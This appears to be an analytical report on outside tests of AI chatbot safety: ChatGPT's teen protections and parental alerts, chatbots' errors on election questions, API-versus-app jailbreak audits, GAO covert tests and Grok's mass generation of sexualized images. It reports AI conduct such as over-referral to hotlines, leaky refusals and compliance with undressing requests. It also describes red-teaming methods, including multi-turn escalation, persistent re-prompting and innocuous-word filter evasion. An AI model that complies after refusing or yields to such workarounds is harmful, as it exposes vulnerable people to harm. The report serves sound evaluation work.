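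Of these, 390 distinct prompts concerned mental health. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided beforehand that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a specific kind of professional or a general medical resource. Deciding in advance stops testers from adjusting the standard after they have seen the answers. The institute then ran the prompts on linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, with these results for the 201:

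| Share of responses that… | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| named a crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| referred the teenager to a specific professional | 68% | 58% |
| pointed to a general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| gave at least one of these resources | 77% | 74% |
| encouraged talking to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| used urgent language, such as advice to call 911 | 88% | 78% |

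The institute's headline finding was that ChatGPT missed more than one in four crisis referrals. It made 74 percent of them after the launch, down from 77 percent before, so it had already been missing nearly one in four. The drop amounts to about six responses. If each response counts as an independent trial, the margin of error on the comparison is about 8 points, so chance could easily produce the drop. The ten-point falls in hotlines and referrals to professionals are only just outside their margins of error.

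The results by topic are better evidence of a change. The share of responses naming a hotline fell from 63 percent to 3 percent on depression prompts and from 64 percent to 32 percent on psychosis prompts, but rose from 4 percent to 58 percent on substance use prompts. On suicide and self-harm prompts, where a hotline matters most, the share fell from 88 percent to 77 percent, although the share offering some resource stayed at 88 percent.

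A chatbot could score perfectly on these measures by adding a hotline to every answer, so the Youth AI Safety Institute also looked for unnecessary referrals. The psychiatrists had judged that none of 30 prompts about ADHD called for a crisis resource, but ChatGPT included one in its answers to 27 of them. Teenagers who see a hotline in every answer may stop reading it. Adding more hotlines would therefore not fix the problem, which is that ChatGPT distinguishes poorly between serious and minor messages.

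ChatGPT refused every request for romantic or sexual roleplay, both before and after the launch, and generally did not supply methods of self-harm or plans for restrictive eating. The psychiatrists and other clinical reviewers considered much of the crisis advice sound. After the launch, responses were about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level rather than an eighth-grade level. The share of responses to the crisis prompts that contained a follow-up question, which can reveal whether a teenager is in immediate danger, fell from nearly all to 13 percent.

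OpenAI had also announced that ChatGPT should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. The institute tested this with 168 prompts on the accounts of a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old, and most answers were functionally the same as before. When a tester said friends were worried about how much time the tester spent talking to ChatGPT, it gave the same reassurance in both rounds: "You don't have to stop talking to me." The unchanged answer is good evidence that the new mode had not fixed that problem.

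Where answers did change, the new mode may not be the reason. The Youth AI Safety Institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between July and late September, and that the tests cannot separate such a change from the effect of the teen settings. Running the same prompts on adult accounts in both periods would have helped to tell them apart. If hotlines had also disappeared from the answers given to adults, a general update would be the more likely cause.

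The institute also did not calculate inter-rater agreement, which is how often two people give the same response the same score. This hardly matters for whether a response names a hotline, which is clear-cut, but it matters much more for judgments such as whether a friendly phrase implies feelings. All the accounts were based in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the testers did not try voice conversations or image generation.

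The overall rating, "Unacceptable Risk", is less informative than the separate results. It depends on standards the Youth AI Safety Institute describes in *How we conduct AI risk assessments*. For the gravest harms, the institute requires a product to detect at least 95 percent of clear crisis disclosures, a threshold it bases partly on clinical guidance. ChatGPT fell short of this threshold both before and after the launch. The institute rates a harm with severe consequences "High" if it is unlikely and "Unacceptable" if it is any more likely. OpenAI never promised to meet the 95 percent standard, so missing it doesn't make a safety claim false.

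Common Sense Media had rated ChatGPT a moderate risk for teenagers in August 2025 and a high risk that October. The institute warns that its tests have expanded since then, so the worsening ratings do not show that the product got worse.

### Silent alerts and a three-hour delay

The most damaging result was that more than a dozen newly linked accounts produced no alerts. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran this test on free accounts with no chat history. Testers played four invented teenagers in a suicidal, self-harm or eating-disorder crisis. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all of them included explicit disclosures.

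OpenAI then disclosed that the controls took about three hours to activate. The company told the Associated Press that "the bulk" of the tests may have finished before the controls were active, as ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) reports. The institute then checked its accounts and found that some had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer, but it stood by its conclusion.

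The institute has not said how many accounts had been linked for long enough, and the strength of its evidence depends heavily on that number. Suppose there were 16 accounts and that, once a link is active, a conversation of this kind triggers an alert with probability *q*. The chance of getting no alerts from all 16 is (1 − *q*)¹⁶, which is below 5 percent when *q* is more than about 17 percent. Getting no alerts from 16 accounts would therefore show, with 95 percent confidence, that such conversations trigger alerts less than about 17 percent of the time.

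If eight of the accounts had been linked too recently, the other eight would show only that alerts work less than about 31 percent of the time. If only four accounts were left, the limit would rise to 53 percent, so alerts could work half the time and still be consistent with the result.

Even that would be a poor result for a parent who relies on the alerts. It would also contradict OpenAI's original promise, though not the newer, hedged one. The institute could settle much of the argument by publishing how long each account had been linked, or by linking new accounts, waiting a day and running the same conversations again. OpenAI could also settle much of it using its logs.

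The institute's theory that alerts depend on an account's history is based on the only four alerts it received, all from accounts used in its wider testing. Before the launch, testers sent 990 prompts from one linked account over several weeks, including 541 that the psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource. They received two alerts, one three hours and the other three days after the first disclosure of a crisis. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 in the same category, and received two alerts, each within an hour of testing on the relevant topic.

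The dates fit the history theory poorly. The screenshot of the later self-harm alert comes from a test on August 28, three days after the second round began, so the account had weeks of sensitive conversations only if testers had used it before that round. The eating-disorder alert came from a test on September 11. OpenAI had made that kind of alert available only the day before, so the account could not have produced one earlier, whatever its history. The theory may still be right, but recent links in some accounts and unreliable detection in the others would explain the missing alerts just as well.

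The same four alerts suggest that ChatGPT's alerts became faster, with delays falling from hours or days to less than an hour. This improvement got less attention, and two alerts per period are too few to confirm it. Faster systems are possible. In the institute's tests of mental-health apps designed for teenagers, similar disclosures led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes. Those services are much smaller than ChatGPT, which would have to keep false alarms manageable across far more conversations.

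OpenAI told the institute about the three-hour delay while reviewing a draft of the assessment, and then added the requirement to its help page. This is a much clearer case of a critic's influence than the launch of parental controls, because OpenAI made the addition after seeing the findings and it addresses the exact point the test had raised. The addition improved what the company tells parents, but neither side has said that OpenAI changed how the alerts work.

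### Disputes over facts and disputes over design

Fried (2026) reports OpenAI's other objections in *Not safe for kids* and points out that the two sides partly disagree about what the safeguards are supposed to do. More testing can establish whether an alert went out, but not how much freedom a parent's settings should leave a teenager.

OpenAI told Fried that its larger-scale data shows an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period of the tests. That doesn't contradict the institute's result, because OpenAI was describing what real users saw, while the institute measured the share of responses to a fixed set of grave prompts that included a hotline. The number of hotlines shown could rise because more teenagers used ChatGPT, or because ChatGPT gave hotlines to people who didn't need them, as it did with the ADHD prompts. To answer the institute, OpenAI would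 have to publish the share of real crisis conversations in which a hotline appeared, before and after the launch.

The disagreement over Study Hours is mainly about design. A parent can set hours when a teenager's new chats open in Study mode, where ChatGPT is supposed to guide the student with hints and questions. The Youth AI Safety Institute found that a teenager could leave the mode by making one small edit to a message, and that ChatGPT then completed every assignment in the test. OpenAI does not dispute this. It told Fried that the exit is intentional and that it chose a flexible design after consulting education experts and teenagers.

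OpenAI's help page accurately describes "Study Hours" as a setting for how new chats start, so the test did not refute that claim. Parents might not understand this from the name, but a survey of parents would be better evidence of that than more homework prompts.

OpenAI has a weaker defense of its homework reminders. It had announced that the reminders would appear when a teenager tried to shortcut an assignment and would redirect the teenager to Study mode. In the institute's 80 runs with Study mode off, the reminder appeared 91 percent of the time, but ChatGPT completed the assignment in every run. Before the launch, it had completed the assignment in about 80 percent of runs.

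OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a plan to predict whether a user is under 18 and move younger users to a more protected version of ChatGPT. The Youth AI Safety Institute tested the system on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent about 1,000 prompts on topics such as puberty and middle-school homework, and eventually gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies but never moved the accounts to the teen version.

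According to Fried, OpenAI says that it deliberately bases each prediction on several signals, that a prediction can take up to two weeks, and that users get some extra content protection in the meantime. The institute's seven-day test was too short to show that a system with a two-week limit has failed, but it can show that a child may spend at least a week in the adult version. The institute saw no sign of extra protection during that week. A longer test, with the same sensitive prompts on the first and last days, would show whether the interim protection exists and whether the switch ever happens.

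The remaining disagreement is about whether it is worse to treat a child as an adult or an adult as a child. Acting on a stated age would protect a child immediately, but it would also restrict adults who are joking or writing fiction, and anyone the system misclassifies has to verify their age through an outside service. When a user plainly and repeatedly claims to be 13, the institute has the better argument, because OpenAI could apply the full teen protections temporarily while its system gathered other evidence.

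### CCDH's 2026 test

CCDH returned to ChatGPT in November 2026 with *Safety Not Found*, shortly after Oregon sued OpenAI. OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) covers the lawsuit, which CCDH says its earlier research is helping. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) reports the new results, giving the group's name as the Center for Countering Digital Harm. CCDH classed 41 percent of responses to simulated children as harmful, and 82 percent when its testers used simple workarounds. ChatGPT also failed to notify parents in almost all cases.

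The fall from 53 percent in *Fake Friend* to 41 percent may not show progress. Newsroom America does not give the number of prompts or accounts, or any response from OpenAI. If CCDH had used 60 different prompts in each year, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 points. The 53 percent figure also came from the API, without a child's account.

The 82 percent figure is hard to reconcile with the Youth AI Safety Institute's finding, published weeks earlier, that ChatGPT generally did not supply dangerous methods. The institute's testers had also tried pretexts. The two groups may have used different prompts, tested different versions of the product or defined "harmful" differently. Each group could score a sample of the other's transcripts to show how much of the gap comes from the scoring.

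The two groups agree on alerts, and CCDH's result could be especially useful here. OpenAI's main objection to the institute's test was that many of the account links had not yet become active. That objection does not apply to CCDH's test if CCDH waited more than three hours after linking its accounts and still received almost no alerts.

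## One set of questions put to many chatbots

When ChatGPT fails a test, OpenAI may be at fault, or the problem may be one that no company has solved. A critic cannot tell which by testing ChatGPT alone. If the critic puts the same questions to several companies' chatbots and one of them rarely fails, the other companies cannot claim that the problem is impossible to solve. A comparison also helps customers choose between products, and the company that does best can advertise the result.

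A ranking of chatbots is fair only if they all get the same questions, on the same dates and under the same settings, and the same people or software grade every answer by one standard. Otherwise a low score may reflect a harder question or a stricter grader. Few comparisons meet all these conditions.

### Seven chatbots on voting rules

In the autumn of 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) compared how seven products answered voters' questions about the US midterm elections. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), by IFPG's founder, presents the interim results. The consultancy Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. It took most of the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions,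 so they are probably closer to what voters ask than questions invented by testers.

In an October sample of answers from seven chatbot products about how to vote, 13.9 percent were wrong or outdated. Some of these errors were minor, but 5.9 percent of all answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten. If each product gave the same number of answers, the other four averaged about 7 percent. The overall rate depends on which products the testers include, and three of these seven are Google's.

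A chatbot that often declines to answer can have a low error rate, but it also gives fewer correct answers. When the testers asked voting questions in Spanish, 32 percent of the responses were refusals, error messages or blank, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. A ranking should therefore report correct answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The Washington Post ran a similar comparison that October. In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) report that six chatbots produced more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county, and that in 48 percent of cases they failed to say which congressional district the address was in. The US has a little over 3,100 counties, so the testers probably requested about one guide per county and gave each chatbot different counties. The comparison can still be fair if they assigned the counties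 at random, because with several hundred guides per chatbot, the easy and hard counties roughly even out.

OpenAI and Anthropic had both promoted partnerships to supply their chatbots with trusted election information. But ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that was not on the ballot, and Claude listed local politicians in Wyoming as candidates for federal office. These errors contradict what a reader would infer from the companies' claims more than the claims themselves, because promoting a partnership is not the same as promising that every answer will be right.

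National Public Radio (NPR) covered the IFPG study on November 2, the day before the election, in McQue (2026), *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026) summarizes the companies' replies. Microsoft told NPR that it had "made improvements" to Copilot's election answers, but nobody can check this without error rates from before and after the changes. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, Microsoft had published no policy for the midterms. This makes it harder to say which safety claim a wrong deadline from Copilot refutes, even though it can keep someone from voting just as easily as a wrong deadline from Claude.

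### The API and the app

Anthropic objected more specifically that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because IFPG had done part of its research through an API. IFPG replied that it had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

The objection is reasonable in principle, because Anthropic had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve its responses to people who ask for voting advice, and an API test would miss that change. The objection casts more doubt on the ranking than on the overall error rate. One of the seven products, Google's AI Overviews, appears among ordinary search results, so the testers presumably saw it much as the public does. If they tested Claude through the API, the settings differed between companies.

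IFPG's reply would be more convincing if the group published the comparison behind it. With 50 answers from each interface and an error rate of around one in three, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 18 percentage points, so a test of that size could miss a large difference. Until the numbers are public, one in three is best read as Claude's error rate in IFPG's set-up, not on Claude's own website. That rate still matters to people who use other companies' apps built on Claude's API.

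In January 2024 about 50 election officials, researchers and other experts tested five models through developer interfaces (APIs), and they acknowledged in the Las Vegas Sun that these do not always give the same answers as the web chatbots. Kirgis and colleagues (2026) later measured the difference in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, a study of how chatbots respond to users with delusional ideas. GPT-4o's harmful behaviors were nearly twice as intense on average through the API as in the chat interface, where it referred users to help 40 times more often. With GPT-5 the gap was much smaller, and the chat interface did worse. Critics therefore can't apply a standard correction to API results. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by examining general tests of ability rather than particular harms.

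A Canadian audit compared the two routes across several companies. Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026), in *Online Harms AI Audit*, tested four chatbots on harms listed in a Canadian online-safety bill, such as inciting violence and inducing children to harm themselves. An AI model played a determined user who starts with an innocent topic and works toward a harmful request over as many as 20 turns. A second model, from a company outside the test, graded every reply. The researchers ran ten harmful requests in English and French, up to three times each, for 60 valid runs per product and route. They counted a run as a failure of the safeguards if the chatbot complied in full:

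| Product | Failures through the API | Failures in the app |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 62% | 67% |
| ChatGPT | 62% | 38% |
| Claude | 2% | 7% |
| Meta AI | no public API | 5% |

ChatGPT's figures may reflect extra protections in OpenAI's app, but they may also reflect a difference in models. The researchers tested GPT-5.3-chat through the API, while the app mostly used the smaller GPT-5.3-mini and sometimes the more powerful GPT-5.5. Steel and colleagues conclude that they cannot separate the effect of the app's safeguards from the effect of the model. They also reached the API through a broker, OpenRouter, which may pass requests to an outside host, so the API figures may not match what a developer would get directly from the company.

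The same doubt applies to the API test in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend*. To credit or blame a company's added safeguards, a critic needs to confirm and record which model the app is serving on every run, since the app may switch between models. A critic who only wants to know how well the product protects its users can test the app alone.

Claude failed once in one set of 60 runs and four times in the other, a gap that could easily be chance, so it only weakly supports IFPG's reply. Companies train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and that training applies wherever the model runs. Getting a registration deadline right depends more on whether the chatbot looks up the current rules, and that can vary with the interface.

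Meta AI's rate, by contrast, was low because a filter blocked 87 percent of its runs, mostly at the harmless opening message, before the simulated user had asked for anything dangerous. Steel and colleagues argue that the most resistant products prove that the others' failures come from a design choice that can be fixed. Claude's results support this better than Meta's do, but the audit did not measure how often any of the four products turns away people with legitimate questions. A second set of prompts, harmless but on the same sensitive topics, would show how often this happens.

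The researchers used new accounts with no earlier conversations. This keeps the comparison even, but most real users have a history that chatbots can draw on. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* cites evidence that identical prompts can get different answers in real users' sessions for this reason. Researchers at MIT were studying the same effect on election questions in 2026. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they considered it too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

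### Different answers on different days

A chatbot can also give the same person different answers to the same question, because it generates each answer partly at random, the company may have updated the model, and the web pages it consults may have changed. When the Canadian audit repeated a request, the safeguards held on some attempts and failed on others 27 percent of the time. This happened for half of the requests to Gemini and 35 percent of those to ChatGPT, but only 5 percent of those to Claude's API. Some of this variation came from the simulated user, which wrote new messages each time.

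For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks to see how the answers changed. They then marked the answers to 22 of the questions by hand, covering subjects from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. One of the five criteria was consistency, meaning whether a chatbot gives materially the same answer over time and across different phrasings.

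Many answers were reliable throughout, and no chatbot repeated the central misinformation on the more sensitive civic topics. Some answers gave outdated figures as current, or presented a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. Chatbots were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer.

Even modest inconsistency can distort a ranking based on a single day. If two equally good chatbots each have a 10 percent chance of getting any question wrong on a given day, and both are tested on 22 questions, they will tie on only about one day in five. On more than two days in five, their scores will differ by at least two questions, or 9 percentage points, and a reader would conclude that one is better. If the test runs daily for ten weeks, their average scores will usually be within about 2 percentage points of each other.

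This example probably exaggerates the problem for Full Fact's questions, because it assumes that every answer is equally likely to change, and most of the real answers seem to have been stable. But a single day's results are only enough to show large differences, such as the one between Claude and Gemini in the Canadian audit. Asking the same 22 questions for ten weeks also reveals little about how chatbots answer other questions. An MIT team avoided both limits in 2024 by asking a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day until the November vote. The team collected more than 16 million answers, according to Fortune (2025).

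Daily testing can also catch the effects of an update. Google released a new version of Gemini's model partway through the Canadian audit, and Steel and colleagues repeated their full API test on it. The overall failure rate rose only from 58 to 62 percent, but failures on self-harm fell from 10 of 12 runs to 4 of 12, while failures on the bullying of children rose from 1 of 6 to all 6. Each category had few runs, and with several categories to compare, some large swings are likely by chance. Still, a critic who had tested only one of these two categories would have reported either a big improvement or a big decline.

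### Covert tests by a government watchdog

In spring 2026, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, posed as ordinary users and asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok for help with an attack. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), released on November 18, describes the tests. GAO randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a bombing scenario and two to a scenario about the electrical grid. It labeled the results A to D and did not reveal which company each letter stood for.

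Each of the four products took under 12 hours to supply information that GAO judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. Investigators checked the material with experts and through their own research and surveillance. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the investigators had decided beforehand to end a test once they had potentially feasible information or after 24 working hours without it. They could not verify every step of the plans, and they used "viable" to mean that a person could probably carry out the plan, not that the attack would succeed.

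GAO writes that its prompts "triggered the platforms' safeguards" in every case, and that the investigators then got around them. The trade publication Nextgov wrote that the guardrails "failed to prevent" the plans in the same tests (Dille, 2026, *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds*). Both descriptions are accurate, because the chatbots refused particular messages or removed information, but the investigators still had the plans by the end of the test.

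OpenAI's reply shows how much the two measures can differ. Brinsa reports that the company reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses from the test and found that three fell short of its current policy. By that count, more than 99 percent of the responses were acceptable, yet GAO still obtained a viable plan. If each response had an independent 1 percent chance of breaking the policy, the chance of at least one violation in 325 responses would be about 96 percent. A safeguard that stops nearly every bad answer can therefore still fail against someone who keeps asking, unless the company also cuts off the user. One company suspended the investigators' account, but only after the test was over.

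NPR's reporters had found a milder form of this when they tested five chatbots before the midterms. All five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four produced lists for some of the invented voters within two or three more prompts. Bot Mutiny quotes IFPG's researchers, who call these "leaky refusals". OpenAI objected that the reporters had set out to elicit a particular response and that most voters do not use ChatGPT that way. The objection has some force for voting advice but much less for attack planning, because a person planning an attack would be just as persistent.

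GAO's four tests show that in the spring of 2026 determined investigators could defeat the safeguards of all four leading chatbots, so the weakness was not limited to one company. Four successes in four tests imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the investigators' average success rate in tests like these is above about 47 percent. But GAO tested each company only once, and one success in one attempt implies only that the rate for that company is above 5 percent. Random assignment kept the investigators from choosing which company faced which scenario, but two products per scenario were too few to balance out the differences between products. GAO sensibly did not rank the companies, because the tests can't support a ranking.

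These tests also don't show how much the chatbots add to what an attacker could do anyway. In its summary of *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, GAO acknowledges that the information was not new but says the danger is speed, because plans took hours instead of weeks or months. To measure the time saved, a second group of investigators could work through the same scenarios with only a search engine.

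The results were about half a year old when GAO published them. The companies say their products have changed since, and their officials generally told GAO they would keep improving safety. Repeating the four tests on the current versions with the same stopping rule would show whether the changes made such plans harder to get.

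## Sampling what a live system produces: Grok's sexualized images

GAO's investigators learned what four chatbots would do for a determined attacker, but not how often real users ask for such help. When a product posts its output in public, critics can measure real use by collecting a sample, counting the harmful items and estimating the total. Companies can't object that the testers wrote unusual prompts, because the public wrote them. But the method misses whatever users make in private, and a count of outputs doesn't show how many requests the product refused.

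Critics had this opportunity in the winter of 2025–26 with Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI and the social network X have the same parent company. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), an investigation under Canada's privacy law for businesses, describes three ways to use Grok. Users can tag the @Grok account on X, which replies in the same public thread, use a private chatbot inside X, or use Grok's own website and app. Only @Grok's images are public by default.

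Since spring 2025, users had been able to ask @Grok to edit photographs, including those of strangers. Requests to undress the women in these photographs grew during December, and on December 31 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. @Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the nine days after that, up from 311,762 in the nine days before, according to *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026).

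### Three counts and three definitions

Paul Bouchaud of AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, made the first large count. For *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026), published on January 5, Bouchaud collected 20,000 images that @Grok had made for about 8,500 users. Bouchaud used a Google model to classify whether each image showed a person, how old the person looked, and whether they were in "minimal attire", such as underwear or a bikini. Fifty-three percent of the images showed someone in minimal attire. Bouchaud checked 100 images by hand and found the same proportions, though a sample of that size can confirm the 53 percent figure only to within about 10 percentage points.

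Two larger estimates followed on January 22. CCDH, which published *Fake Friend*, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images. Conger and her colleagues at The New York Times analyzed 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand.

| Study | Dates of the images | What it counted | Share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | December 25 – January 1 | People in minimal attire | 53% |
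| CCDH | December 29 – about January 8 | Photorealistic people in sexual poses or situations, in underwear or swimwear, or with sexual fluids | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | January 1 – 7 | Sexual images of women | 41% |

The results are closer than they look. Women made up 81 percent of the people Bouchaud's software found in minimal attire, so about 43 percent of all the images showed women dressed that way, close to the Times's 41 percent. CCDH also counted men and children, and it included people in ordinary clothes if their poses were sexual. Its sample covered the peak of the surge, which was just beginning when Bouchaud's sample ended.

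A fourth estimate, by the independent researcher Genevieve Oh, is harder to reconcile with these. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports that she counted about 6,700 sexualized images an hour over one day in early January. TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* reports that she found 85 percent of Grok's images were sexualized. If both figures describe the same day, @Grok was posting about 7,900 images an hour, well under half the average of 20,000 that the Times's total implies. Oh probably captured only part of the output, and that part may not have been typical.

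All of these counts include images that are neither pornographic nor illegal. Musk's bikini picture, for example, would count under both Bouchaud's and CCDH's definitions. The share of images that broke a law, or even xAI's own rules, must be lower than 53 or 65 percent, but none of the studies estimated it.

Researchers also depend on being able to collect what X publishes. Conger and colleagues got their total from an analytics company, Tweet Binder. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the German group AlgorithmWatch into sexualized images on the platform. X had also sued CCDH in 2023 over its data collection for an earlier study.

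### How CCDH reached three million

The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces CCDH's results. The software classified 12,995 of the 20,000 sampled images as sexualized, or 64.975 percent. Multiplying that share by a total of about 4.62 million images gives CCDH's estimate of 3,002,712 sexualized images. Each sampled image represents about 231 images on X.

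A random sample this large has little sampling error. The 95 percent margin of error is a little under 0.7 percentage points, or about 30,000 images in a total of three million.

The software's mistakes matter much more. CCDH used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which scored 95 percent on a measure called F1, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026). The score falls when the software flags harmless images or misses sexualized ones. If *T* is the number of images it flags correctly, F1 is 2*T* divided by the sum of the number it flagged and the number it should have flagged.

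Suppose the 95 percent applies to the "sexualized" label. If every mistake was a false alarm, the sample contained only about 11,760 sexualized images (12,995 × 0.95 ÷ 1.05). If every mistake was a miss, it contained about 14,360 (12,995 × 1.05 ÷ 0.95). The scaled-up total could therefore be anywhere from 2.7 to 3.3 million. That uncertainty of about 300,000 either way is ten times the sampling error, although the two kinds of mistake probably cancel out partly. "About three million" is a fair summary of CCDH's evidence, as long as readers know that it includes swimwear.

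The estimate for children is more sensitive to classification errors. CCDH found 101 sexualized images that appeared to show children, or 0.5 percent of the sample, and scaled this up to an estimated 23,338. Software that wrongly put one image in 200 into this category would have flagged about 100 images even if the sample had contained no images of children. That error rate could therefore account for the entire estimate for children while barely affecting the three million figure.

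The hand checks make the smaller figure credible. Red Hot Cyber reports that CCDH's staff looked at every image the software had classed as showing a child, to confirm that the person was clearly a minor. This would remove most false alarms but would not find children the software had missed, so the estimate is probably too low. In South West Londoner's *Concerns rise over online harm after data reveals scale of sexualised images*, a CCDH spokesperson described the whole sample as "manually reviewed", but according to Red Hot Cyber, staff reviewed only the images classed as showing children.

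Even with perfect checking, 101 is a small number. Sampling error alone puts the total between about 19,000 and 28,000.

Bouchaud's results suggest a lower figure. The Google model classified about 2 percent of the images, or roughly 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Bouchaud checked these by hand and found 30 of young women or girls in minimal attire, some of them very young. If 30 in 20,000 were typical of all 4.62 million images, the total would be about 6,900. The gap between 30 and 101 in samples of equal size is too large to be chance, so it must come from differences in definitions, dates or software. CCDH's broader definition and later dates may explain its higher figure, but both studies support a total in the thousands.

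### Consent

None of the studies measured consent. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at users' prompts, so CCDH's total mixes edited photographs of real people with pictures of invented ones. It would also include bikini pictures that people requested of themselves.

Much of the coverage misreported what the studies had counted. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, described the three million images in CCDH's estimate as "non-consensual". The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reported that more than half of the AI images on X showed people with their clothes "digitally removed", but Bouchaud had counted images of people wearing little, regardless of how the images were made. AI Forensics later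 made a similar slip in *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), which describes the original study as an analysis of non-consensual images.

A large share of the images were probably non-consensual. The requests Bouchaud collected often included the words "her", "put", "remove" and "bikini". Some teenagers had posted photographs of themselves with innocent requests, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then asked @Grok for sexual versions, which it supplied. Of 50,000 posts that tagged @Grok, 95 percent were replies, nearly all of them to someone else's post. But many of the 50,000 didn't ask for an image (about a quarter or more did), so the 95 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many images lacked consent.

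Researchers could have made a better estimate without much difficulty by checking, for a few hundred of the sexualized images, whether @Grok had edited a photograph, who had posted the photograph and who had asked for the change. The public thread would often show all three.

In their defense, X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that "adversarial users" had evaded their safeguards with harmless-looking words such as "paint" or "floss". Such wording may explain some of the more extreme images, but @Grok also complied with plain requests, such as one to put a girl in a tiny black bikini.

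### X's restrictions and the second measurement

X and xAI restricted @Grok in two main steps, while regulators opened investigations and two governments blocked Grok. The sequence below combines the companies' account to the Privacy Commissioner with the timeline in AI Forensics' brief and press reports.

| Date | X and xAI | Governments, regulators and researchers |
|---|---|---|
| December 28 | Begin a crisis response | |
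| January 2 | | French authorities open an investigation |
| January 5 | | AI Forensics publishes its first count; Ofcom, the British communications regulator, contacts X |
| January 8–9 | Limit @Grok's image tools to paying users; block prompts for sexualized images of real people | The European Commission extends an order to preserve documents about Grok |
| January 10–12 | | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok; Ofcom opens an investigation |
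| January 14 | Announce a ban on editing real people into revealing clothing; extend the block to the private chatbot, website and app | California opens an investigation |
| January 22 | | CCDH and The New York Times publish their estimates |
| January 26 | | The European Commission opens an investigation |

Sources date the paywall to either January 8 or 9, perhaps because of time zones. They disagree more seriously about when the block on prompts began. X first announced the block on January 14, in a statement quoted in Kapoor (2026), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*, but the companies later told the Privacy Commissioner that it had applied to @Grok since January 8.

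The clearest safety claim in the affair is X's January 14 statement that it had taken measures to stop @Grok from allowing "the editing of images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis". xAI's usage policy already prohibited pornographic depictions of people, but that was only a rule for users.

AI Forensics measured @Grok's output again on January 13 and 14. The share of images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from 53 percent to below 10 percent. The brief does not give the size of the second sample, but even with 500 images the margin of error would have been below 3 points, so the fall was too large to be sampling error.

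Most of the drop must have happened before the January 14 announcement, since the second measurement ended that day. The paywall and the earlier block are more likely causes. The block could have lowered the share by making @Grok refuse requests, and the paywall could have done so by changing who was asking, because users with verified accounts had made 22 percent of the images before it and almost all of them afterwards.

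The change of users could explain the whole fall, but this seems unlikely. If 10 percent of verified users' images had always shown people in minimal attire, the figure for everyone else must have been about 65 percent for the overall share to reach 53 percent. AI Forensics could rule out such a large difference by comparing verified users' images from the two periods. The craze may also have been fading by itself. Tracking how many requests @Grok refused would help to distinguish a better safeguard from a drop in demand.

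X reported a smaller improvement than AI Forensics did. In March it told the Privacy Commissioner that its measures had cut "unwanted sexual content violations by Grok" by about half, whereas AI Forensics found a fall from 53 to under 10 percent, a cut of more than four-fifths. The two figures may both be right, since X was counting violations of its rules and AI Forensics was counting people in minimal attire. But X did not say how many violations there had been before the cut, so the Commissioner could not tell how many remained.

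Conger and colleagues report that the paywall greatly reduced the number of images @Grok made. The number of sexualized images therefore fell by more than their share did.

### Workarounds and private images

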